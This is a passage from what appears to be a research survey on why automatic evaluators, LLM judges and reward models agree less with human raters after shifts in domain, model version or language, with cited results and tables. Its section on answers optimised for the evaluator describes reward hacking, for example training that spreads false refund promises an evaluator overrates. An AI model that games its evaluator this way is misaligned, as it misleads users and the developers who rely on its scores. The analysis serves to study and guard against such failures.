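Fine-tuning on a few ratings from the target dataset helped more than the adapters did, at least on ConTurE, which has 1,066 replies from advanced chatbots. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a simplified version of PoE on about 50 of these rated replies and used about 50 more to decide when to stop training. The correlation rose by more than 0.11, the largest gain on any dataset. They report even larger gains with more ratings, but they tested on the full datasets, including the replies used for fine-tuning. This overlap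 matters little when those replies are 5% of the test set, but it inflates the results at 20%.

### Translation metrics on medical text

Machine translation is a better field for studying evaluators fitted to human ratings, because WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has published such ratings for years. Developers have used these ratings to fine-tune metrics such as COMET. In COMET, a language model turns the source text, its translation and a human reference translation into lists of numbers, and a small network learns to predict the human rating from these numbers.

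Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, tested whether metrics trained on WMT ratings work on biomedical text, which those ratings did not cover. They used abstracts of medical papers that 21 systems had translated for an earlier WMT task. The existing reference translations were unreliable, so professional translators wrote new ones, and other linguists checked and corrected them. Then 46 linguists with experience of medical texts marked up to five errors in each translated segment, usually a sentence, and gave each error a type and a severity. The number and severity of the errors determine the segment's score. For each document, one linguist rated every system's translation so that the ratings would be comparable. This produced about 25,000 ratings in 11 language directions.

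The medical translations differed from WMT's in quality as well as subject. More segments were error-free (72%, against 45% in the WMT data), but the faulty ones were worse. A different mix of good and bad translations can raise or lower a correlation even if the evaluator works as well as before. Zouhar and colleagues therefore needed a baseline that the mix would affect but the domain would not. They chose BLEU, chrF and TER, which compare words or characters with the reference and are not trained on ratings. They then calculated by how much each of the other metrics outperformed these baselines in each domain.

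The table averages their Kendall correlations by type of metric.

| | WMT text | Medical text | Lead over surface metrics, WMT | Lead over surface metrics, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface metrics (3) | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| Language model, no fitting to ratings (3) | 0.184 | 0.245 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Language model fine-tuned on ratings (7) | 0.286 | 0.220 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Prompted LLM (2 versions of GEMBA) | 0.251 | 0.166 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

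The fine-tuned metrics lost about two thirds of their lead on medical text, while the lead of the language models without fitting grew.

The estimated loss depends on the baseline metric. On medical text, TER's correlation fell from 0.140 to 0.100 while BLEU's rose from 0.134 to 0.213, so the change of domain affected at least one of them. The fine-tuned metrics' lead over TER shrank by only 0.03, but their lead over BLEU shrank by 0.15. The new references may also have been better than WMT's, which would help metrics that rely on a reference. But the same pattern appears in two metrics that use no reference. The correlation fell from 0.294 to 0.205 for the version of COMET that sees only the source and the translation, and rose from 0.121 to 0.267 for the corresponding version of Prism, which was not fitted to ratings.

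That version of Prism was the worst of all 15 metrics on WMT text but the third best on medical text, so a firm that had chosen its metric from the WMT results would have rejected it. Fine-tuned metrics lost accuracy, but that isn't a reason to replace them with BLEU, because a version of COMET was still the best metric on medical text, at 0.284.

To find the cause, Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET with different amounts of WMT data. Its results on medical text levelled off as the amount of data grew. They would have peaked early and then fallen sharply if COMET had first learned to judge medical text and then lost the ability by specialising in WMT text. The researchers also gave the underlying language model extra training on medical text without ratings. This improved BERTScore, which uses the same language model but no ratings, but did not improve COMET.

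Medical ratings did help COMET, raising its correlation from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000. The first thousand provided more than half of the gain. So COMET can judge medical translations if it has suitable examples. By analogy, the software firm would do better to have people rate some of its tax conversations than to train its evaluator on thousands of unrated ones.

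### The claim that fine-tuned metrics are robust

Zouhar and colleagues report that the organisers of the 2022 WMT metrics task had reached the opposite conclusion, calling fine-tuned metrics robust to different domains and recommending them over older ones. That year's test covered news, social media, online shopping and conversation. WMT often reuses domains, and the ratings used to train the metrics came mainly from earlier WMT tests, so the metrics may have seemed robust partly because they had been trained on similar text.

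The two results could also both be right if metrics carry over to some domains but not others. Comparing vocabulary would not necessarily show which domains those are. In Zouhar's data, news shares about as much vocabulary with medical text (an overlap of 0.36) as with shopping text (0.35).

More recent WMT results also give little support to the claim of general robustness. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that older metrics outperformed fine-tuned ones. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent's Hunyuan team, 2026) reproduces the official 2026 WMT results for eight language directions. The table shows how well the metrics agree with people on individual segments and on the ranking of whole translation systems. WMT changed its segment measure between the two years, so the segment figures are comparable only within a year.

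| | Segments, 2025 | Systems, 2025 | Segments, 2026 | Systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted LLM (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | 0.489 | 0.849 | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| chrF (shared characters) | 0.554 | 0.789 | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| BERTScore (no fitting to ratings) | 0.553 | 0.770 | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMET-22 (fine-tuned on ratings) | 0.539 | 0.709 | 0.610 | 0.862 |

COMET-22, which was trained largely on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019, did worse than chrF on both segments and systems in 2025. In 2026 it did slightly better than chrF on segments but still worse on systems.

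A new domain is only one possible reason. Lavie and colleagues point out that the 2025 texts were deliberately difficult, the segments were as long as paragraphs, and the test covered more languages than before. Some translation systems had also been developed to score well on automatic metrics. To allow for this, the researchers recalculated the rankings on a selection of systems. COMET-22's agreement with people rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely changed. Most of COMET-22's deficit in ranking systems therefore seems to come from developers optimising for metrics like it, which would be a problem even on familiar topics.

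The 2026 results are more favorable to prompted judges. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well as Gemini 3.6 Flash, and both scored far above the fine-tuned metrics at both levels. The choice of model still mattered. An evaluator using the older Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.510 on segments, below chrF. These averages combine all domains, so a judge could have the highest average and still be weak in one domain.

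### Prompted judges on twenty tasks

A prompted judge does not need training on ratings from a particular domain, but its agreement with people can still vary between domains. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 language models on 20 datasets with more than 70,000 rated items. Where possible, they prompted the models with the instructions given to the human raters.

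GPT-4o was among the best models. The table shows its agreement with people on six datasets alongside a human ceiling, which is the average agreement between one rater and the combined verdict of all raters.

| | Measure | GPT-4o | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Summaries, factual consistency | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| English–German translations, 2020 | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |
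| Topical-Chat replies | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Persona-Chat replies | Spearman | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The ceiling set by human agreement helps to show whether a low score comes from a weak judge or a hard task, much as the surface metrics did for Zouhar and colleagues. Raters had trouble agreeing on the safety of conversations, but GPT-4o's verdicts were also worse than chance. On chat, people agreed moderately well with one another, and GPT-4o agreed with them much less. All the models, including GPT-4o, had low correlations with human ratings of how engaging a text was.

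Four of the datasets come from ROSCOE and all contain step-by-step reasoning by language models, which allows a closer comparison of topics. For the properties that people graded on a scale, GPT-4o's correlation with their grades was 0.82 on school mathematics, 0.57 on questions about everyday situations and 0.49 on whether one sentence follows from another. The five other models that reliably returned valid answers also did best on mathematics.

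An evaluator's agreement with ratings can change even when the task and language stay the same. GPT-4o's correlation with ratings of English–German translations was 0.63 on WMT data from 2020 but 0.22 on data from 2023. For Chinese–English, it fell from 0.54 to 0.17. The cause is unclear because the texts, the translation systems and possibly the rating method had changed. Still, anyone relying on the 2020 results would have greatly overestimated GPT-4o's agreement with the 2023 ratings.

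Bavaresco and colleagues also tried asking the models to reason before answering, adding rated examples to the prompt and rewording the instructions. None of these changes consistently improved agreement with people. All the models agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on machine-written text, as BenGER's judges did on German legal solutions.

### Medicine, law and expert raters

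For properties graded on a scale, every model in Bavaresco's study correlated better with non-experts than with experts. The researchers speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria. However, the two groups mostly rated different datasets, so the experts' texts may have been harder to judge. Experts and crowdworkers both rated the safety of one set of 350 conversations, and GPT-4o agreed about equally poorly with each group (kappa of −0.20 with experts and −0.22 with crowdworkers).

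Agreement was close to chance on the study's medical safety dataset, where the six most reliable models had kappas between −0.03 and 0.01. Models often gave an explanation instead of a verdict, and the researchers replaced each invalid answer with a random one. Random answers pull kappa towards zero, so the low scores reflect both poor judgment and failures to answer. The two problems need different fixes, since a clearer prompt might make a judge give a verdict without making the verdict correct.

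The results for GEMBA, the prompted LLM in Zouhar's experiment, are harder to dismiss. It was much better than BLEU, chrF and TER on ordinary text, but no better on medical text. However, GEMBA used a GPT-3-era model, and the much newer judges in the 2026 WMT test are clearly better at scoring translations in general.

Judges don't always fail on expert subjects. BenGER's main judge agreed fairly well with human graders on legal solutions written by people. Grading a legal exam may be easier than assessing medical safety if the judge has a detailed marking scheme to follow. For the software firm's tax questions, the judge's performance would probably depend heavily on whether it was given the relevant rules or had to rely on its training.

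### Whether prompting removes the shift

Prompting removes one known cause of domain shift. Zouhar's experiments traced COMET's weakness to the ratings used to fine-tune it, and a prompted judge has no such fine-tuning. But GEMBA still lost its whole lead on medical text, while BERTScore and Prism held up, which suggests that fine-tuning is not the only cause.

The companies that make chat models also train them on human feedback, usually without publishing which subjects it covers. A judge may therefore have learned what people prefer in some domains but not others. This could explain GEMBA's result, but Zouhar and colleagues couldn't test it because they didn't know what data its underlying model was trained on.

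Choosing a judge by its results in one domain can also fit the evaluator to that domain. In Bavaresco's study, GPT-4o agreed with raters better than Mixtral 8x22B did on recipes (0.78 against 0.60) but worse on a set of summaries (0.35 against 0.54). A firm that tests several models and prompts on its billing complaints and keeps the best is fitting its evaluator to billing complaints, even though no model's weights change.

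So prompting partly hides the shift. A firm that uses COMET for medical text can look up the source of the ratings COMET was trained on and see that medicine is missing. It usually can't check the training data of a commercial chat model, which will return a score even if it has never learned what makes a good tax answer. The firm can find out whether the model judges tax conversations well only by having people rate some of them and comparing their ratings with the model's.

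## Experiments that separate new questions from new answers

An evaluator scores an answer to a question, and either can be unlike anything in its source data. When the software firm's customers start asking about tax, both change at once. If the evaluator then agrees less with raters, the firm can't tell whether the questions or the answers caused the drop, so it doesn't know when to collect more ratings. If the new questions caused it, the firm needs fresh ratings whenever customers raise a new subject. If the new answers did, it needs them whenever it upgrades its assistant, even if customers keep asking about double charges.

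### An early test on a reward model

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tests changes to questions and answers separately. An existing reward model picked which of two summaries of a text people had preferred. The researchers machine-translated the text (the question), the summaries (the answers) or both from English into French, Spanish and German. The table gives averages over the three languages. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and how often they are right.

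| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy over three times as much as translating the text did, and it left the model more overconfident. LeVine and colleagues also garbled a growing share of the words at random. With lightly garbled summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence. Confidence fell to match accuracy only when the summaries were close to nonsense, so it was least reliable on slightly unfamiliar answers.

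The model's accuracy fell surprisingly little even when the text being summarized consisted of random words, so it was probably choosing the better-looking summary and making little use of the text. Its steady accuracy on new questions may therefore not be a strength. An evaluator that barely uses the question stays accurate when the questions change, but it would miss a fluent answer to the wrong question. Part of the drop on translated summaries could come from machine translation making good summaries worse.

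LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the two rewards alone, using an "energy score":

E = −log(exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

The score is high when both rewards are low. Given one pair of translated summaries and one English pair, it was higher for the translated pair 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When only the text was translated, it was higher 63% of the time. At a threshold that classified 95% of one kind of input correctly, the score misclassified about 71% of the other kind. One weakness is that the score depends on the overall level of the rewards, which Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined for each prompt. Two bad answers to a familiar question can also look unfamiliar.

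### Judges that meet newer models' answers

Firms upgrade their assistants more often than they translate them. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated an upgrade using olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Nine models attempted each problem 20 times. Four older or smaller "weak" models solved 17–26% of the problems on average, and five "strong" models solved 42–50%.

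The researchers paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so that a judge couldn't succeed by recognising a better model's style. The weak and strong test sets used the same problems, which kept the questions fixed while the answers changed. The judges were built from three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B), each trained by supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) or both together, and no judge was given answers from its own base model. GPT-4o generated the example explanations.

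Singh and colleagues measured consistent accuracy, which counts a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the correct answer in both orders. Flipping a coin each time would score 25%. A_strong(J_weak) is the accuracy, on strong models' answers, of a judge trained on weak models' answers, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over the nine combinations of base model and training method. The last row covers both sets of training answers.

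| Measure | Definition | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | A_strong(J_weak) − A_weak(J_weak) | −3.6 | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Refresh advantage | A_strong(J_strong) − A_strong(J_weak) | +4.1 | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Backward compatibility | A_weak(J_strong) − A_weak(J_weak) | −1.1 | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| Compatibility shift | A_weak(J_strong) − A_strong(J_strong) | −1.6 | −3.4 to +1.9 |
| Question generalisation | A(unseen problems) − A(seen problems) | −4.9 | −10.2 to +0.6 |

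All nine judges trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers. Each test set had 2,500 pairs, so a drop of less than about three points could be chance for any one judge, but all nine scores fell. Training on strong models' answers instead helped all nine. Ministral-8B trained with both methods combined gained the most, rising from 53.3% to 60.9%. Judges trained with supervised fine-tuning alone gained at most two points.

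To test question generalisation, Singh and colleagues compared new answers to problems from the training set with new answers to problems the judge had never seen. The trained judges were less accurate on the unseen problems in 17 of 18 cases. The two sets of problems were about equally hard, since the untrained base models scored only 0.3 points lower on the unseen ones. The trained judges had therefore probably memorised something about the training problems, perhaps the final answers. They still beat the untrained models by a wide margin on unseen problems, so they had also learned something more general.

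Unseen questions therefore hurt these judges' performance at least as much as out-of-date answers did, whereas LeVine's reward model was far more sensitive to new answers than to new questions. The two results are compatible because the size of each effect depends on how large the change is and how much the evaluator relies on the question. Singh's unseen problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the change was much smaller than a move from billing to tax would be.

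### Whether stronger models' errors are harder to spot

The future-proofing measure can't show that old training data caused the drop. A strong model's wrong answers might be more convincing, in which case any judge would do worse on them. The untrained base models provide a way to check this. The table shows average consistent accuracy on unseen problems.

| | Weak models' answers | Strong models' answers |
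|---|---|---|
| Untrained judges | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Trained on weak models' answers | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained on strong models' answers | 53.4% | 55.0% |

The untrained judges did 3.5 points worse on the strong models' answers, almost exactly the same drop as the judges trained on weak models' answers. The comparison is rough because the untrained judges' scores are so much lower, but the greater difficulty of judging strong models' answers could explain the trained judges' whole drop.

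The refresh advantage avoids this problem by comparing two judges on the same answers. Judges trained on strong models' answers did slightly worse on average on weak models' answers, so the advantage isn't explained by strong models' answers being better training material overall. Subtracting backward compatibility from the refresh advantage leaves a benefit of 5.2 points from matching the training answers to the test answers, and it is positive for all nine judges. Strong models' errors are thus harder to spot, but judges can learn to spot them. After retraining, eight of the nine judges were more accurate on strong models' answers than on weak ones.

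The difficulty can be much greater when a judge has to mark a single answer. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning, and each model then marked the others' answers as correct or incorrect. In mathematics, on problems that every model got wrong at least once, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern, though they still accepted most correct answers. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other surface errors, whereas strong models more often made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

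A drop in specificity from 0.68 to 0.17 would make the Rogan–Gladen correction badly wrong. Suppose a firm upgrades its assistant and the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 70%. Its judge passes 90% of correct answers both before and after the upgrade, but the share of wrong answers it passes rises from 32% to 83%. The judge's overall pass rate is then 88%, and correcting it with the old specificity gives an estimate of 96% correct instead of the true 70%.

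A more capable judge is only a partial remedy. *Variation in Verification* found that judges that solve problems better usually also mark answers better, but on hard problems the extra ability helped little. Replacing a small judge with GPT-4o also helped little when the answers came from strong models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. On very difficult mathematics, three leading models judged a larger share of their own solution steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a judge that approved every step would agree with the human markers exactly as often as the steps were correct, so the result shows only that the models judged more accurately than they would have by approving everything.

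### Retraining and worst-case training

Retraining a judge from scratch for every new model is expensive, so Singh and colleagues also tried training old ones further. They gave the DPO judges trained on weak models' answers one more pass over strong models' answers. The table shows consistent accuracy on strong models' answers.

| | Old judge | Old judge, trained further | Trained from scratch on strong models' answers |
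|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that, for Ministral and Mistral, further training an old judge gives most of the benefit of training one from scratch, but their own scores contradict this. In both cases, the further-trained judge scored about four points below the one trained from scratch. The near-zero differences they cite match the further-trained judge's gain over the old judge. The further-trained judges performed more evenly across weak and strong models' answers, but for Ministral and Mistral this was mainly because they got worse on the weak ones. Further training used only about a third as many steps as training from scratch, so a longer run might do better.

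A firm can also try to prepare for shifts that it can't foresee. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, trained reward models to minimise the worst loss over every distribution D within a distance ρ of the training data:

min over r of max over D of E_D[−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))].

y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ turns the difference in reward into the Bradley–Terry probability. In practice, the algorithm shifts at most a fraction ρ of the total weight in each small batch to the comparisons the model currently gets most wrong.

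Average accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs from several fields, rose only from 72.3% with ordinary training to 72.9% with ρ = 0.2, which is within the noise. Accuracy rose more on reasoning, from 66.8% to 71.4%, but fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on a set of deliberately tricky chat questions. The average dropped to 61.0% with ρ = 0.4 and to 46.4%, below chance, with ρ = 1. Choosing the best ρ requires results on the new data, which a firm without target ratings doesn't have. The method also only reweights existing comparisons, so it can't teach the model about a kind of answer that the training data lacks.

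### Two kinds of reward model

The design of the reward model also affects which shifts it can handle. An explicit reward model has a layer that outputs a score. An implicit one is a language model that DPO has trained directly on preferences, with the reward

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained model and its starting version give to answer y, and β is a constant. An answer scores well if training made the model more likely to write it.

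In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preferences. On held-out data from the same source as the training data, each kind won about half the comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model won more than 90% of the comparisons, but by only 3 points on average. It also won in separate tests that changed only the prompts (from Reddit posts to news articles) or only the models that wrote the answers.

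Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to wording. When an explicit model learns from one comparison, the reward of some other answer changes in proportion to

⟨h(new), h(preferred) − h(rejected)⟩,

where h is the language model's internal representation of a question and answer. A paraphrase has a similar representation, so its reward moves the same way. In an implicit model, the change also depends on which exact words the answers share, so raising one answer's reward can lower a paraphrase's. The researchers trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed, then reworded the answers. The explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time.

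In more realistic tests, neither kind was better across the board. The table shows accuracy averaged over six base models.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
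| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better than the implicit ones on new wording, but when trained on chat they did worse on mathematics and code. A firm whose assistant will phrase things differently after an upgrade therefore has good reason to choose an explicit model. The choice is much less clear for a new subject. After training on mathematics alone, both kinds performed close to chance on chat and code.

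### Answers optimised for the evaluator

Answers can also change because a developer trains the system to score well on the evaluator. This is more dangerous than an ordinary upgrade because the training seeks out the evaluator's mistakes. The usual objective rewards a high score and penalises distance from the starting model π₀. Its solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y) / β),

where r̂ is the evaluator's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the evaluator overrates an answer by e points, training multiplies that answer's odds by an extra exp(e / β).

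Suppose 1% of the assistant's answers promise a refund the firm won't pay, and the evaluator scores them one point too high. All answers otherwise deserve the same score. With β = 0.25, the multiplier is e⁴ ≈ 55, so after training about 36% of answers contain the false promise. The evaluator's average error was 0.01 points on the original answers, too small for ordinary checks to detect. After training it is 0.36 points, and the higher scores look like an improvement in quality.

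In a recent experiment, training the simulated user UserLM-2.0 to fool a fixed detector made it worse at fooling other detectors than giving it no reward for naturalness. Lin and colleagues measured a milder effect when they trained a small chat model for two rounds on its own new answers, using a reward model to select the better ones. On an automatic benchmark, the chat model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with an explicit reward model and to 11.1% with an implicit one. The explicit reward model had also performed better on changed answers.

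Developers can retrain the evaluator as the system changes, but this normally requires new ratings. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead proposes importance weighting of the old comparisons. The developer controls both versions of the system, so it can calculate how much more likely the new version is than the old one to write each answer, without using a classifier to estimate this. But if the old version rarely promised refunds, there will be few comparisons with such promises to reweight.

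Some evaluator errors do less damage. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) concludes that training language models on an LLM judge's verdicts is robust to the judge's mistakes. Three leading models from different companies graded the results, which reduces dependence on any one model. The paper acknowledges that the judges could still share biases that matter more as the answers change. Random errors are probably fairly harmless because a system can't learn to trigger them, but it could learn to exploit a systematic bias toward confident promises, which all three graders might have.

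*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) isolates the evaluator's errors by using the same standard throughout. One large model supplies the verdicts used to train smaller judges, then grades the systems trained on those judges' scores. A system that scores well with a small judge but poorly with the large one must have exploited the small judge's errors, though people might still disagree with both judges.

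### From mathematics to conversation

Mathematics suits these experiments because answers can be checked against a key. Correctness doesn't depend on raters' taste, which could change between the weak and strong models' answers, so any change in accuracy comes from the judge and the texts. Conversations have no such key, so the judge would have to be compared with customers' ratings. A newer assistant may change what customers expect as well as what they read, and that comparison would mix the two effects.

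Questions and answers are also hard to separate in a conversation. In Singh's experiment, the problem stays the same whichever model answers it. But when the software firm upgrades its assistant, the new version may ask for the invoice number more clearly, and the customer then sends the right one. Everything she writes after her first message depends on the assistant's answers, so an upgrade changes her messages too.

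The effects are unlikely to be the same size in other settings. When Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on MMLU-Pro with two of the base models, the drops on strong models' answers were only 0.1 to 1.8 points, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. The researchers also kept only problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and they told the judges to ignore style, although style matters a great deal to customers.

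The direction of the effect is more likely to hold. The older dialogue metric USR also agreed with raters much less on replies from more advanced chatbots, but different people rated those replies, so the comparison is less clean than Singh's. A cleaner test would have the same people rate an old and a new assistant's replies at the same points in real conversations, before the different replies can change what the customer says next.

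## Why raters are missing for many languages and settings

To check an evaluator in a new setting, a software firm needs people who can read and rate conversations from that setting. For English-speaking customers, it can usually just hire them. If it launches in Yoruba, or in Bambara, a major language of Mali, it may struggle to find suitable raters, and the remedy depends on why they are hard to find.

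### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text and labelled data, but studies use different cutoffs. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020) sorts languages into six classes by how much data exists for them, from class 0, "The Left-Behinds", to class 5, which includes English and Arabic. The 2026 survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge...* uses this scheme and counts classes 0 to 3 as low-resource. *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. It classifies languages with at least 1% as high-resource and those with less than 0.1% as low-resource. By this measure, Arabic, with 0.62%, is medium-resource, as is Thai, which the survey counts as low-resource.

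*Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) sorts 6,420 languages by number of speakers and by whether they are in institutional use, stable, endangered or extinct. But a rater usually has to read the language as well as speak it. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) divides mainly spoken languages by literacy. Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba have many readers and an adult literature. Bambara, Wolof and Oromo have a fairly stable spelling, but few people read them fluently and only a handful write them well. Most African languages with a writing system have almost no readers.

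### Speakers who rarely read their language

Bambara has more than 15 million speakers. Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal had ten speakers correct automatic transcripts of 53 hours of recorded speech. All nine who answered a questionnaire had university degrees, but six had been studying written Bambara for less than three years, because Malian schools teach in French. The team needed 36 hours of labour for each hour of speech when working at home, where power cuts and poor internet connections are common. Three transcribers who worked in an office needed about 30 hours. Professional transcribers of English typically need three to six.

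Rating a conversation takes less writing than correcting a transcript, so these figures overstate the difficulty for raters. In *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues, 2025), using an improved speech recogniser to draft the transcripts cut the labour per hour of speech by about half, though it did not increase the number of people who can read Bambara.

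Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, had the same problem with Fongbe, a West African language with 2.3 million speakers. Their Fongbe raters rated their own speaking 4.57 out of 5, but their reading 3.00 and their writing 2.00. Schools in Nigeria and Niger teach Hausa, and the Hausa raters rated their reading 4.00. Written Fongbe uses accents to mark the tones that distinguish "harvest" from "build" and "neck", so a rater who reads with difficulty could miss serious errors.

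Even fluent readers may lack the right equipment or an agreed spelling. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) reports that Igbo evaluators had no suitable keyboard for typing accents. *QuaSR* (2026) covers speech recognition for four languages of Vanuatu, using about 33 hours of archive recordings. The transcripts vary in spelling, so raters of written text in those languages might disagree about what counts as a mistake.

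### Where researchers look for raters

Researchers usually hire raters through online marketplaces. *AfriHate* (2025), a hate-speech dataset, reports that Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific had no annotators for African languages, so its team recruited and trained native speakers. But *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test, found three native speakers each of Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Nyanja and Amharic on Upwork. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) also used Upwork to find people to rate computer-generated speech in eight languages, including Oromo and Shona, but relied on community contacts for Hausa and Yoruba. So when one marketplace has no raters for a larger African language, another may have them.

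Communities of researchers can also supply raters. *AfriGuard* (2026), another safety test, recruited three raters for each of ten languages through an African AI community. When the raters of a language disagreed too often, the organisers told them and asked them to review their labels, without saying which ones were in dispute. Agreement then became substantial. However, this was agreement after a second look, and the raters may agree less on new texts.

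Volunteers are a less dependable source of ratings. Njifenjou and colleagues had language models write conversations in 29 languages, then looked through mailing lists, LinkedIn and personal contacts for native speakers to rate them. Thirty people rated 219 conversations.

| | Speakers (millions) | Raters | Rated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 375 | 14 | 87 |
| French | 321 | 6 | 50 |
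| Spanish | 595 | 5 | 34 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 3 | 25 |
| Vietnamese | 86 | 2 | 23 |
| The other 24 languages | – | 0 | 0 |

The number of raters for each language depended more on whom the researchers knew than on how many people speak it. The researchers contacted 16 of the 30 raters themselves and found another eight through referrals. Even Arabic, which had the most raters, had a narrow group of them, since all 14 were women and 12 were students.

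GPT-4o scored conversations in all 29 languages. Njifenjou and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 8B to write the final dataset largely because of those scores. The dataset includes 10,167 Swahili dialogues and 8,182 Yoruba ones. In Yoruba, GPT-4o had given Llama's conversations only 2.26 out of 5, slightly less than the 2.38 it gave another model's, and no Yoruba speaker rated either set.

Volunteers also drop out. Forty people registered to rate translations into Kupang Malay, spoken in eastern Indonesia, for *Lius* (2026), but only 18 had finished after two months. The researchers excluded four raters for giving every translation the same score. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a planned study of two Namibian languages, will draw on about 40 volunteers who already support the project. Its organisers acknowledge that this biases the selection.

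Projects sometimes fall back on raters who helped make the data. *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025), a collection of documents in five African languages, used three raters per language, mostly translators who had worked on the collection. They know the languages well, but they may prefer translations that resemble their own. The TukaBench team kept its raters and translators separate to avoid inflating agreement.

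Some teams have no speaker of the language they are working on. *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform* (2024 contest, published 2025) describes researchers who entered a translation contest and couldn't check their output in Aragonese, Asturian and Aranese because none of them spoke these languages of Spain. *Massively Multilingual Text Translation For Low-Resource Languages* (2024), a thesis, reports that Eastern Pokomchi, a Mayan language of Guatemala, is harder to assess than Frisian or Welsh. Its author worked with field linguists on the Quechuan languages of South America, but the trust needed for such collaborations takes years to build.

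Cost is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. OpenBibleTTS paid each rater $80 for the whole task. At that rate, three raters for each of Njifenjou's 29 languages would have cost about $7,000, though rating conversations may take longer than rating audio clips. GPT-4o, however, scored 8,700 conversations and 34,800 character descriptions for less than $100, so a team without a budget for raters has an obvious reason to use it instead. Cost can also limit how many languages a study covers, and AFRIDOC-MT cites it as the reason for rating translations in only one direction.

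An organisation that already has a workforce can collect far more ratings. *PARIKSHA* (2024) obtained 90,000 human evaluations in ten Indian languages through Karya, an Indian company that pays people for language work. Nine of the ten languages are low-resource by the survey's cutoff.

### Dialects, specialists and private conversations

One language may need several groups of raters, because a rater who doesn't know a customer's dialect may mark an ordinary phrase as an error. Bambara transcribers had trouble with small differences between dialects. The Namibian study plans five to ten raters for each of the two varieties it covers, Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, so it needs 10 to 20 of its roughly 40 volunteers unless some rate both.

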